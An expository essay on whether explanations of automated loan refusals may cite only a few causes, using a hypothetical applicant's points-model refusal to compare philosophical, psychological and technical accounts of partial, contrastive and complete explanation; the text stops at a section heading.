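# Partial explanations of automated decisions: everyday selection of causes versus complete causal accounts

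## A refused loan and two ways to explain it

An automated decision is one that an organisation reaches by running data about a person through a computer program. Lenders use such programs to decide on credit, employers use them to sift job applications, and some public bodies use them to assign benefits or choose files for inspection. The decider is the organisation that uses the program and is responsible for the result, and the affected person is the one whose loan, job or benefit is at stake. American and European law both entitle affected people to some explanation, at least in credit cases. A letter of refusal has room for only two or three causes, though a single refusal can have thousands. There is still dispute over how much of the decision the explanation must cover.

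People also choose which causes to mention when they explain things to each other, mostly without noticing. A man who arrives late mentions the cancelled train. He leaves out the job that made him travel and the storm that brought down the power line, and nobody accuses him of hiding anything. It is less clear whether a lender may do the same, because it has its own interests in which causes it mentions and the applicant usually cannot check what is missing. A lender that gives two reasons for a refusal may be explaining the decision or hiding the other reasons, and its letter could be worded identically in either case.

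### Ana's application

In a hypothetical case, Ana applies for a loan from a lender that uses a points model. The model gives her points for each of five factors and adds them up, and the lender lends to anyone who reaches the cut-off of 600.

| Factor | Maximum | Average of applicants just above the cut-off | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 210 | 150 | 145 |
| Length of credit history | 180 | 100 | 95 |
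| Debt relative to income | 150 | 115 | 95 |
| Recent credit applications | 100 | 85 | 55 |
| Income | 170 | 155 | 170 |
| **Total** | **810** | **605** | **560** |

The middle column has its origin in the official commentary on US credit rules, which suggests comparing a refused applicant with people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) quote this commentary in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

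Ana's score is 40 points below the lender's cut-off, so the lender refuses her a loan. Its letter gives two reasons, too many recent applications for credit and too much debt for her income. Both are true in that she earned fewer points on each than people who only just passed. The lender does not mention her payment record or the length of her credit history, where she also lost points, or the cut-off, which it had raised from 550 to 600 a month earlier. Under the old cut-off, the same file would have got her the loan with ten points to spare.

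### Many causes, few of them mentioned

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis uses a car crash to show how much any short explanation leaves out. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car jointly produced the crash, which probably would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. Each has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, so the crash's causal history includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis calls the whole truth about such a history the "whole explanation", and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know it or pass it on.

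A complete causal account of an automated decision covers less than Lewis's whole explanation. It describes the inputs, every computational step, the training of the model, and the human choices behind them, but leaves out more distant causes, such as the ancestry of the people involved. A decider therefore cannot dismiss the demand for a complete account merely by pointing out that Lewis's whole explanation is out of reach. How hard it is to give a complete account depends on the model.

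Selection means citing some causes of an outcome and omitting others. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, most of them from psychology and philosophy. He concluded that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event and instead select one or two causes. There may be many more. When the psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a fatal car accident in a story of a few paragraphs, it included over 20 events and 30 causes. Miller also says that selection is biased towards causes that are abnormal, recent or intentional, so even if everyone explains things this way, that doesn't show the practice is harmless.

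Some of the factors people leave out are background conditions, which the outcome depended on but which speakers do not call causes. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is the better explanation. In the account that Miller reports from Hilton and Ben Slugoski, oxygen is a background condition because it is present at every launch, while faulty seals are not. The cut-off of 600 in Ana's case is harder to classify. It looks like the oxygen because it applies to every applicant this month. But it was 550 last month, and somebody at the lender decided to raise it, which makes it look much more like the seals.

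### What the question compares

Selection is not arbitrary, because questions usually imply a comparison. Miller borrows two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton to describe it. The fact is the outcome that occurred, and the foil is the alternative with which the questioner compares it. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing what made the difference between the two. Lewis gives the example of his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it does not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, because it would have been just as much a cause of going to Oxford.

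Ana's question can have at least three foils, and they need not lead to the same answer.

- Why did the lender refuse her rather than grant the loan? She was 40 points short, and some selection from the five factors will account for that.
- Why did it refuse her when it lent to her neighbour? Here the answer lies in the differences between two files, and a factor on which both earned the same points drops out.
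- Why did it refuse her this month when it would have lent to her last month? The lender raised the cut-off. All five factors drop out, since her file is the same on both sides of the comparison.

Each answer is correct for its own question, so whoever chooses the foil determines much of the answer. This seldom causes trouble in conversation because, as Miller notes, people are good at inferring the foil from language and tone. But a lender that sends its letter before Ana has asked anything has to assume a foil, and only the first of the three keeps the lender's own conduct out of view.

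### Two technical forms of the short answer

Software can now produce short explanations automatically, and two forms dominate the debate. One is feature attribution, a set of numbers measuring how much each input contributed to a model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every such method needs a reference point, whether or not it is stated. Ana's table shows that the contributions depend on this reference point. Measured against applicants who just passed, her five contributions add up to −45, the gap between 560 and 605, and her income contributes +15. Measured against the maximum, they add up to −250 and her income contributes nothing. Both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports the numbers should also report the assumptions.

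A counterfactual explanation is a statement of a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The standard illustration comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 it would have made the offer. In their definition some variables take new values, all the others stay constant, and the model returns a different score. For Ana, one such statement is that with 95 points for recent credit applications instead of 55 she would have reached 600, though several other changes would each have reversed the refusal too. (The term is easy to confuse with the foil. The foil is a different outcome; the counterfactual here is a different input.)

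Both forms hold the lender's rules fixed and explain the refusal only through Ana's data. The cut-off is not an input, so a counterfactual explanation of this kind cannot mention that the lender moved it. Attribution also leaves out the lender's decision, even though that decision can affect the result. If the reference group is "applicants just above the cut-off", raising the cut-off changes the group and makes Ana's attribution scores worse, although nothing about her has changed.

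### What a complete account would contain

For Ana's points model, a complete causal account is quite feasible. It would start with the data the lender held on her and the full table of points, including how many points each possible number of recent applications earns. Then come five look-ups, four additions and one comparison:

145 + 95 + 95 + 55 + 170 = 560, and 560 is less than 600.

That is the whole computation, and Ana could check it with a pencil. The rest of the account covers who chose these five factors, which past borrowers' records the lender used to set the points, what it counted as a bad loan, and who raised the cut-off and why. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that this part is indispensable, because people cannot learn why a model has the rules it has from a description of the model. They have to look at how it was developed.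 The whole account might fill a few pages. A lender with a model this simple may have reasons to give a shorter one, such as protecting a trade secret or preventing applicants from gaming the score, but it cannot claim that a full account is impossible.

Many lenders now use more complex programs. One kind, a neural network, turns inputs into an output through long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on past data rather than from a programmer. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that Nubank, a digital bank founded in Brazil, uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million people. Its main component has 330 million weights and reads the amounts, dates and description text of a customer's raw transactions. A second component adds 291 features, such as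 credit bureau scores. In the final stage of training, the bank used 203 million rows of past customer data to train the network to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

A complete account of one refusal by such a system would have to include all of this. Reading out the weights alone, at one per second, would take more than ten years. The network takes in up to 2,048 fragments of transaction data per customer, so at roughly one multiplication per weight per fragment, the trace of a single decision would contain up to about 700 billion multiplications. The account would also need every adjustment that each batch of other people's records made to the weights during training. Some networks of this kind are larger than Nubank's. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the financial technology company Revolut with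 up to a billion weights, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records and tested on credit scoring among other tasks. General-purpose language models have many billions of weights.

Length is only part of the problem with a complete causal account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can know every weight and every step of a network exactly, and repeat any run of it perfectly, and still not understand how it works. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they grant that the full trace of a network's computation on a given input, which always exists, is accurate, precise and a valid causal explanation. They want a compact explanation instead, in terms of the concepts the network learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to supply such explanations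 by reverse-engineering networks into algorithms people can follow. They have found many individual mechanisms, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes most current work as addressing only fragments of the goal, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still classes the field as largely qualitative.

So nobody could answer Ana's question with the second kind of account. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have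 led to a different result.

Some of the account is usable, though the weights are not. Anyone can read the target, "65 days late, six months on", which somebody at the bank chose when other definitions of a bad customer were available. The cut-off is a single number, however large the network behind the score. These human choices stay short and readable as models grow, but a letter that lists only facts about the applicant leaves them out.

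### Where the views divide

There are five competing views of what the lender owes Ana. The first is that every good explanation is partial, and two well-chosen reasons may be all that an explanation can offer. The second is that choosing the reasons gives the decider too much power, and the third is that accountability requires the source code and the model itself. The fourth is that law should fix how lenders choose the reasons. The adverse action notice required by American law is an attempt to do this. A lender must send one when it refuses credit or worsens its terms, and the notice must state the principal reasons, meaning the few main factors. Which factors would come first on Ana's list depends on how their importance is measured. The fifth view is that deciders owe different explanations to different people, so Ana, a regulator and an auditor should not all get the same one.

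These views differ on four questions. Is the line between a cause and a background condition a matter of fact, or does it rest on a moral judgement about who should have acted otherwise? When does a true but selective explanation wrong the person who gets it? Philosophers and psychologists call the worst case paltering, which means misleading someone on purpose by saying only true things. How much choice does a person have in how they explain a given model? And what do people learn from short, contrastive and full explanations?

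## The view that every good explanation is partial

A lender that gives only two reasons for a refusal has a respectable philosophical defence. On this view, to explain an event is to give some of its causes, chosen to suit the question, so leaving out the others is not a fault. As Lewis puts the underlying idea, "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". That information need not name a cause. For example, someone who asks why a CIA man was there when a head of state dropped dead, and is told it was a coincidence, learns that he was not there as part of a plot.

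Lewis thinks all answers to why-questions are partial, and that the only distinction worth making is a fuzzy one between enough information and too little. He compares why-questions to the question of who Bob Hawke is. Nobody expects the definitive biography of the Australian politician in reply, and any sensible answer leaves out most of the truth. Some other questions can be answered completely, as when someone asks who the murderer is and is told "Professor Plum."

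A partial explanation can be true and still be bad. Lewis lists seven ways to explain badly, and falsehood is only one of them. An explainer can also say too little, be right by luck, repeat what the hearer already knows, address a part of the history that the hearer didn't ask about, give more than the hearer can take in, or leave the hearer's earlier mistake uncorrected. A lender that read out the weights of a neural network would give Ana far more than she could take in. The letter she got is short, clear and true, but it may still be a bad explanation by Lewis's list. If she wants to know why the lender would have said yes last month, the letter addresses the wrong part of the history. If she assumes that the standard has always been the same, the letter leaves that mistake uncorrected. Lewis thinks partial answers are unavoidable, but he adds that, other things being equal, more correct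 information is better than less.

Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, argues that the explanations people give are parts of a complete account, which he calls the ideal explanatory text. For a causal process, this text would cover every link in the network of causes leading to the event, along with the mechanisms and laws behind them, and it might be infinitely long. A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it would help someone who had never seen the text answer questions about it. Explanations therefore lie on a scale. Railton puts at the very bottom the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" ranks higher because it identifies one central feature, though it leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter.

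Railton says that even people who could recite long stretches of the text would fit what they said to the occasion, and "there would be no need to flaunt it". He therefore allows explanations to be tailored to their audience, but with a condition. In his account, scientists aim to be able to produce any part of the text, and where they could not fill a gap even in principle, they do not completely understand the event. Railton was writing about science, but the condition makes sense for lenders too. A lender may give Ana two reasons if it could also supply the rest. The lender with the points model could do this, but a lender with a large neural network could fully explain only the human choices around the network.

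### How a question shapes its answer

Lewis and Railton explain why an answer can be partial, but not which part it should contain. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, finds the missing guidance in the question. He analyses a why-question into three components:

- the topic, which is the fact that the asker wants explained;
- the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
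- the relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason the asker wants.

An answer has the form "this, in contrast to the other alternatives, because A". Whoever gives it claims that the topic (the "this") is true, that the other alternatives are false, that A is true, and that A is a reason of the kind requested. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple, but if they ask why he ate it rather than refusing to eat, the answer has to mention his motives. The kind of reason requested, called the relevance relation, can differ even when the alternatives are the same. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be a request for the mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for the function (it brings oxygen to the body).

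Another philosopher, Alan Garfinkel, made the point with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) retells. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. Sutton's answer was true, and the same words could have asked the question he answered, but he left out the part for which he might have had to apologise. The lender's letter to Ana can work in the same way.

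Some relevant answers are better than others. Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer makes it irrelevant. He borrows the example of a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to help explain why Janet did not get in. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so the department is the better answer.

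The weak spot in this theory is the relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no real limit on it, so that almost any truth could count as explaining any other. A lender, for example, could rule out its own change of policy as an answer just by deciding that only facts in the applicant's file are relevant. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) goes further and rejects the idea that context determines which explanations are true. Even if that is right, context could still determine which of the true explanations is worth giving, which is enough to defend short answers.

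Contrastive explanation has support from philosophers who disagree sharply on other questions. The philosopher Khalifa counts among its champions both van Fraassen, the best-known opponent of inferring a theory's truth from how well it explains, and Peter Lipton, the best-known recent defender of such inferences.

### Lipton's difference condition

According to Lewis, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second, had the second happened. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, shows that this rule accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis, a late effect of the untreated disease. Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Jones has paresis, yet it satisfies Lewis's rule, because it would not have been a cause of paresis in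 Jones. Lewis's trip to Melbourne raises the same problem. If Oxford had also invited him, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne rather than Oxford, but it would still satisfy his rule.

Lipton's replacement, which he called the difference condition, compares what actually happened in the two cases. In the 1990 version, which Miller quotes, anyone who explains why P (the fact) happened and Q (the foil) did not has to name something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. So Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had the disease.

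Lipton also argues that a contrastive answer can be better than a complete one, even for someone who could have both. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner has a full explanation, with all the laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. It may not help much, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. An answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is much more likely to tell the owner what to fix.

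### Ana compared with Ben, and with herself a month earlier

Suppose Ben applied in the same week as Ana and got the loan. He scored the same as her on everything except recent applications, where he received the full 100 points.

| | Ana now | Ben now | Ana a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| Length of credit history | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Debt relative to income | 95 | 95 | 95 |
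| Recent credit applications | 55 | 100 | 55 |
| Income | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| **Total** | **560** | **605** | **560** |
| Cut-off | 600 | 600 | 550 |
| Result | No loan | Loan | Loan, had she applied |

Under Lipton's condition, Ana's 55 points for recent applications explain why the lender refused her but lent to Ben. That low score was a cause of her refusal, and Ben's history contains no corresponding low score. Nothing else in the table meets the condition. Ana's debt was also a cause, in the sense that 40 more points there would have got her the loan, but Ben had the same 95 points for debt and still passed. Her debt therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two decisions, although it is one of the two reasons in the lender's letter. It would count as an explanation under Lewis's rule, because Ana's debt would not have been a cause of a refusal to Ben.

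Against Ana herself a month earlier, the only cause that differs is the cut-off.

Both answers are true, and each is complete for its own question. Someone who hears "recent applications" and complains that the lender has left out the length of Ana's credit history is asking a different question. The best thing about the partial view is that one line can give Ana everything she asked for.

The comparison with Ben is simple because he differs from Ana on only one factor. Lipton admits that real cases seldom have a single causal difference, and that his condition needs a supplement for cases with several, especially when they have opposing effects. Compared with the average applicant just above the cut-off, Ana falls short on every factor except income. All four shortfalls meet the condition, which does not rank them. The lender's choice of the two largest is sensible, but the condition does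 not justify it. The explanation also depends on which applicant Ana is compared with. If the lender had chosen someone who matched her on everything except debt, and had 140 points there, the total would again have been 605, but the explanation would have been debt.

Lipton leaves open two more questions that affect Ana. The first is how to describe the cause. Suppose her recent applications were three requests for quotes on the same car loan, all made in one afternoon. "Too many applications for credit" and "compared prices before borrowing" would then describe the same events, and the difference condition does not determine which description to use. The second is how to explain a contrast when there is only one actual case. Lipton says his model works smoothly only where there are two actual instances, such as two patients or two applicants. But most refusal letters are written as answers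 to "Why did you refuse me rather than lend to me?", which involves only one.

He suggests that people often use a second case as a stand-in for a question about their own. When Ana asks about Ben, she may really want to know how her own history would have had to differ for her to get the loan. That question is too vague to answer by itself, because there are so many ways she might have passed. Mentioning Ben holds fixed everything the two share, including similarities Ana doesn't know about, and so gives the question a definite answer.

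### What people do when they explain

Philosophers worked most of this out by thinking about examples, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that they have been reluctant to draw on psychology. Psychologists have been more willing to borrow from philosophy. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) treats every why-question as containing an implicit "rather than", and the answer as a contribution to a conversation, which should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. For example, if the question is why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan rather than defeating it by conventional means, the usual answer is the number of lives that an island-by-island campaign would have taken. If the question is why it bombed Japan rather than North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 the Americans had no nuclear retaliation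 to fear. The war between the United States and Japan was also necessary, but people don't mention it in the first answer because it is common to both alternatives.

In experiments in this tradition, participants read a sentence such as "John laughed at the comedian". They also learn whether other people laughed at this comedian, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he has laughed at this one before. They then say what caused the event. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people use such facts roughly as a scientist uses control conditions, looking for whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Ana could make the same three comparisons, with other applicants, other lenders and other months.

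People's judgements did not always match the models that grew out of Kelley's proposal. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, explained the mismatches by arguing that people look for an abnormal condition, such as the faulty seals in the Challenger disaster, and tested this in two experiments. Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. According to Hilton, participants in several experiments, including the 1986 ones, mostly attributed such an event to the particular occasion. Ana's case is similar if she compares it with last month's. The lender would have accepted the same file then, so the natural place to look for the cause is something about this month.

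Hilton also reports how often people gave combinations of causes, such as something about this person together with this comedian. Combinations made up 61% and 48% of the answers in two studies that printed them among the answer options, and 35% and 37% in two studies that left participants to write them in. These were separate studies, so other differences may have contributed, but the printed options seem to have influenced which reasons people gave, which should worry anyone who writes lists of standard reasons.

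People also adjust explanations to their listeners. In the experiments behind *Attribution in conversational context*, participants read about a boy charged with assault after a school fight and then explained the assault to someone else. Some listeners already knew about the boy, some knew about the circumstances, and some knew about neither. Participants tended to cite what their listener did not know. Those who pay close attention to the impression they make did this no more than others, and if anything did it less.

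These results fit the partial view well as a description of what people do, but they fit the lender's explanation to Ana less well. Ana already knows roughly what she owes and how often she has applied for credit, but she has no way of knowing that the cut-off went up by 50 points. A speaker who followed the ordinary habit of telling listeners what they don't know would mention the cut-off first.

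### From conversation to software

Miller brought this research into computer science. Besides contrast and biased selection, his main lesson for automated explanation is that explanations are social, meaning that people fit the knowledge they pass on to what they think the other person believes. He added that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. He criticized the habit of designing explanations by intuition, which he compared to inmates running the asylum, because the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what helps a layperson.

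Miller concludes only that the way people explain things to each other is a good starting point for building systems that explain, and that using people's biases and expectations can improve their dealings with such systems. He does not argue that a company may leave out whatever people would normally leave out. He also had in mind a setting where the user can ask follow-up questions, as an imaginary conversation in his paper shows. A program has labelled a picture as a spider, and the user asks why it isn't a beetle. The program points to the eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training data. When the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, it replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. Each answer is partial, but after a few questions the user has learned about the training data and the limits of the system. Ana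 has only one letter and can't keep asking, so a selection of causes that would be harmless in a conversation may be much less harmless for her.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that draws up nurses' rotas under twenty policies, with a penalty for each breach. To explain a shift, the program works out what would have gone wrong under the alternative, such as too few staff at night or a nurse working against her stated preference. These contrastive explanations mention the organisation's own rules, so a contrastive explanation need not be limited to facts about the affected person.

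Two formal versions of Lipton's idea show where an explanation can leave out the lender's rule. Miller uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how some variables determine others. For Ana, the total T is the sum of her five scores, and the lender grants the loan if T ≥ C, where C is the cut-off. Miller distinguishes a counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from what he calls a bi-factual question, "why P here but Q there?", where both things happened. Following Lipton, he takes the explanation to be the difference between a cause in one case and the corresponding cause in the other, which can be written as a pair. In the comparison with Ben, the pair is 55 and 100 points for recent applications, and in the comparison with last month, it is cut-offs of 600 and 550. But the second pair exists only if the person who sets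 up the equations treats C as a variable. If they enter 600 as a constant, the model cannot be used to answer Ana's question about last month. Both comparisons raise bi-factual questions, and as of 2021 Miller knew of no work on such questions in explainable AI.

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, take up the comparison of two cases in formal logic, and mention two people with similar backgrounds and different credit risk levels as an example. Let S and S′ be descriptions of the two cases, φ the outcome in the first and ψ the outcome in the second. Their method looks for three statements, θ, θ′ and χ, such that

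- θ and χ are true of S and together guarantee φ and not ψ;
- θ′ and χ are true of S′ and together guarantee ψ and not φ.

The three statements must be as short as possible in total, and among the shortest solutions the shared part χ must be as long as possible. For Ana and Ben, θ is "55 points for recent applications", θ′ is "100 points for recent applications", and χ lists the four scores they have in common. Everyday explanations omit χ, but it matters because Ana's 55 would have done her no harm if she had received 45 more points for her payment record. Finding the shortest solution is hard in general (the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP). If S and S′ contain only applicants' data, the question about last month has no solution, because the two descriptions are identical and no statements about them can guarantee opposite outcomes. The method is defined to return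 an error in this case.

The proposal that did most to bring short explanations into the debate about automated decisions came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in 2017. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a different one next time. They argued that counterfactual explanations can do this without opening the model, so that neither the affected person's lack of expertise nor the company's wish for secrecy stands in the way. To find one, a program searches for altered inputs x′ that make the following sum small:

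λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score the person needs (600 for Ana), and d measures how far the altered data are from the actual data. The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to hitting the target compared with staying close to the actual data. The choice of d determines which of the changes that would get Ana to 600 is closest, and Wachter and colleagues recognised that giving people several counterfactuals may be more helpful than giving one.

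The affected person does not need to open the model, but whoever computes the explanation still needs access to it. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three of the 2017 authors, lists counterfactuals among the methods that depend either on a model's internals or on sending it large amounts of artificial data. The paper's alternative can work from a record of inputs and outputs alone. It measures how far learning one fact about a case should shift a guess about what the system will do, even if the system never received that fact. This is useful to an outside auditor, but it is a different kind of information. Ana's postcode might predict refusals quite well although the points model contains no postcodes, but citing it as a cause would be misinformation by Lewis's definition.

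### From "people do" to "lenders may"

The psychology describes how people usually explain things, which does not show that they should explain them that way. Defenders of the partial view need a further premise, about fairness or about what explanations are for, to reach a conclusion about what a lender owes Ana.

John Zerilli and colleagues make the parity argument, which rests on a premise about fairness, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They say that human decisions are much less transparent than we like to think, and that people who demand the inner workings of an algorithm may be setting a standard no official or judge could meet. When we ask people to justify their actions, we want to know what they believed and were trying to achieve, and we don't ask about their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should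 be given at the same level. If a loan officer could satisfy us by saying that Ana had too much debt, we should not require a trace of the computation just because a program made the decision.

Parity with human explanations is a good argument against demanding every weight in a neural network, but it gives much less support to a lender that leaves out the cut-off. "We raised our standard last month" is exactly the sort of reason people give each other, and a human loan officer could easily understand it and say it. Parity sets the level at which a decision should be explained, but doesn't settle which reasons at that level a decider may omit. The argument also depends on the standard we apply to human officials being high enough, when one might equally conclude that they should explain themselves better.

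In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reject parity itself. They defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. They think this matters in automated transport, among other areas. It might matter there because, if a driver says "I didn't see the lorry", other people know from their own experience how that happens, but the same sentence tells them very little about why a self-driving car failed to detect one. The engineers also need to find the fault, because every car with the same software may have it. Lending has a milder version of this problem. A loan officer's odd judgement affects only that officer's customers, whereas a mistake in the points table affects everyone who applies. Someone needs more information than the two reasons in Ana's letter to find such a mistake,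 but this does not show that the person should be Ana.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to pursue their own aims within institutions that have power over them, and to represent their interests and values to decision-makers. An explanation should therefore help them to act, by showing how the rules work and what they can do about them, and to speak for themselves when a rule is wrong or someone has misapplied it. By this test, an explanation need not be a complete causal account, but it must include what the person needs. The fact that people often leave things out of everyday explanations is not enough to justify an omission.

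Ana's letter is fairly good as a guide to action. She can learn from it that she should stop applying for credit for a while and pay off some debt, though not how much of either would be enough. It is a poor basis for speech. She cannot object that the lender counted her three car-loan quotes as three separate applications, because she does not know how many it counted. She also cannot ask why 560 points were enough one month and not the next. The lender could fix both problems by adding the number of applications it counted and the old and new cut-offs, which would take two sentences. The explanation would still leave out nearly everything in Railton's ideal text.

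## The view that choosing the reasons gives the decider too much power

Two more sentences would have told Ana how many applications the lender counted and what had happened to the cut-off, but the lender decides whether she gets them. Critics of partial explanations mostly accept that an explanation has to leave something out, but they object to letting the organisation that made the decision choose what to omit.

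Barocas and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They call counterfactual explanations and principal reasons "feature-highlighting explanations", because both pick out a few input features and keep the rest of the model hidden. Companies like such explanations because they work with any model, protect trade secrets, can be automated and appear to satisfy the law. Barocas and colleagues argue that these explanations help the applicant only if four assumptions hold. Where an assumption fails, the decider has to rely on its own judgement about the applicant's life.

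### Four assumptions about the applicant

To act on the lender's letter, Ana has to turn "less debt for your income" into something she can do. Suppose she pays off her oldest credit card and closes the account. Her points for debt rise by 40, from 95 to 135, which would be exactly enough. But closing the card also shortens her credit history as this lender measures it, which takes away 30 points, so she scores 570 and is refused again. Barocas and colleagues give the similar case of an applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise his income, and so resets his length of employment. Both applicants have this problem because the explanation treats each feature as something a person can change without affecting the others. Side effects can also help. If Ana just waits, her applications drop off the record while her credit history grows, so she may need less improvement on either factor than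 the letter suggests. To give her good advice, a lender has to guess what she will do.

It also has to compare one change with another, which requires a common scale. Ana's points show what each change does for her score, but not how hard it is for her. Programs that search for the closest counterfactual usually take their scale from data on past applicants. They divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, and add up the results:

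d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of past applicants' values for feature j from their median. Suppose Ana could get the loan either with $6,000 less debt or with no recent applications instead of three. If the MAD is $3,000 for debt and 1 for applications, the first change has a length of 2 and the second a length of 3, so the program recommends paying off debt. At another lender, where the MAD for debt is $1,500, the debt change has a length of 4, so the program recommends fewer applications. Ana's situation is the same at both lenders. The $6,000 may take her a year to save, while the applications will drop off her record without any effort.

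Barocas and colleagues think it would be more sensible to measure changes by how hard they are for the applicant, but that differs from person to person. Which reasons to give also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Good advice includes whatever is easiest to change, whereas an account of what counted against someone may have to include things they cannot change. A lender that looked only for easy changes could hide that a refusal depended largely on race, and the applicant might conclude that the result had been under her control.

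The advice also ignores the rest of Ana's life. She could pay off the debt with the money she needs for rent. The lender's program would count this as progress, but she might lose her flat, and she might still not get the loan. If she then pays another bill late, she loses points for her payment record. The lender did not mention this factor, and people who don't know that a factor counts have no reason to be careful with it.

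Finally, advice takes time to follow, and the model may change in the meantime. Ana could spend six months getting to 600 and then find that the cut-off is now 620. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the advice itself can cause such a change. When many refused applicants follow the same recommendations, they change the data the lender uses to refit its model, and the new model may reject them again. Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a lender that had told Ana she needed 600 would have to give her the loan once she reached it. That would protect her, although lenders might respond by giving reasons too vague to hold them to.

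A related assumption is that the lender can only grant or refuse a loan. Suppose that a score of 600 would get Ana a loan at 18% interest, and a score of 640 would get her one at 9%. The lender has to choose which loan to explain how to get. It could ask her, choose the rate it considers right for her, or choose the one that earns it the most money. If it tells her only how to reach 600, she may never learn about the cheaper loan.

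These failures matter more for advice than for a plain statement of what counted against someone. For example, Ana's debt lowered her score whether or not she needs her savings for rent. But even a plain statement requires choices, such as which group of applicants to compare her with.

A true reason can also be useless by itself. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing although its assets are above the limit and it already owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough to exclude it. A language model that explained the refusal mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed the explanation would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar worked through every possible case under seven sets of rules, some for software permissions and some for US benefits. Under six of them, in at least 95% of the refusals that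 had more than one reason, an applicant could not reverse the decision by fixing just one. These are shares of all possible combinations of facts, so the figures for real applicants may differ. Arunkumar then had 20 language models explain such refusals. Whether an explanation gave a true reason did not help predict whether acting on it could work. The problem is less severe in Ana's points model, because a gain on one factor can make up for a shortfall on another.

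### What the lender wants from its letter

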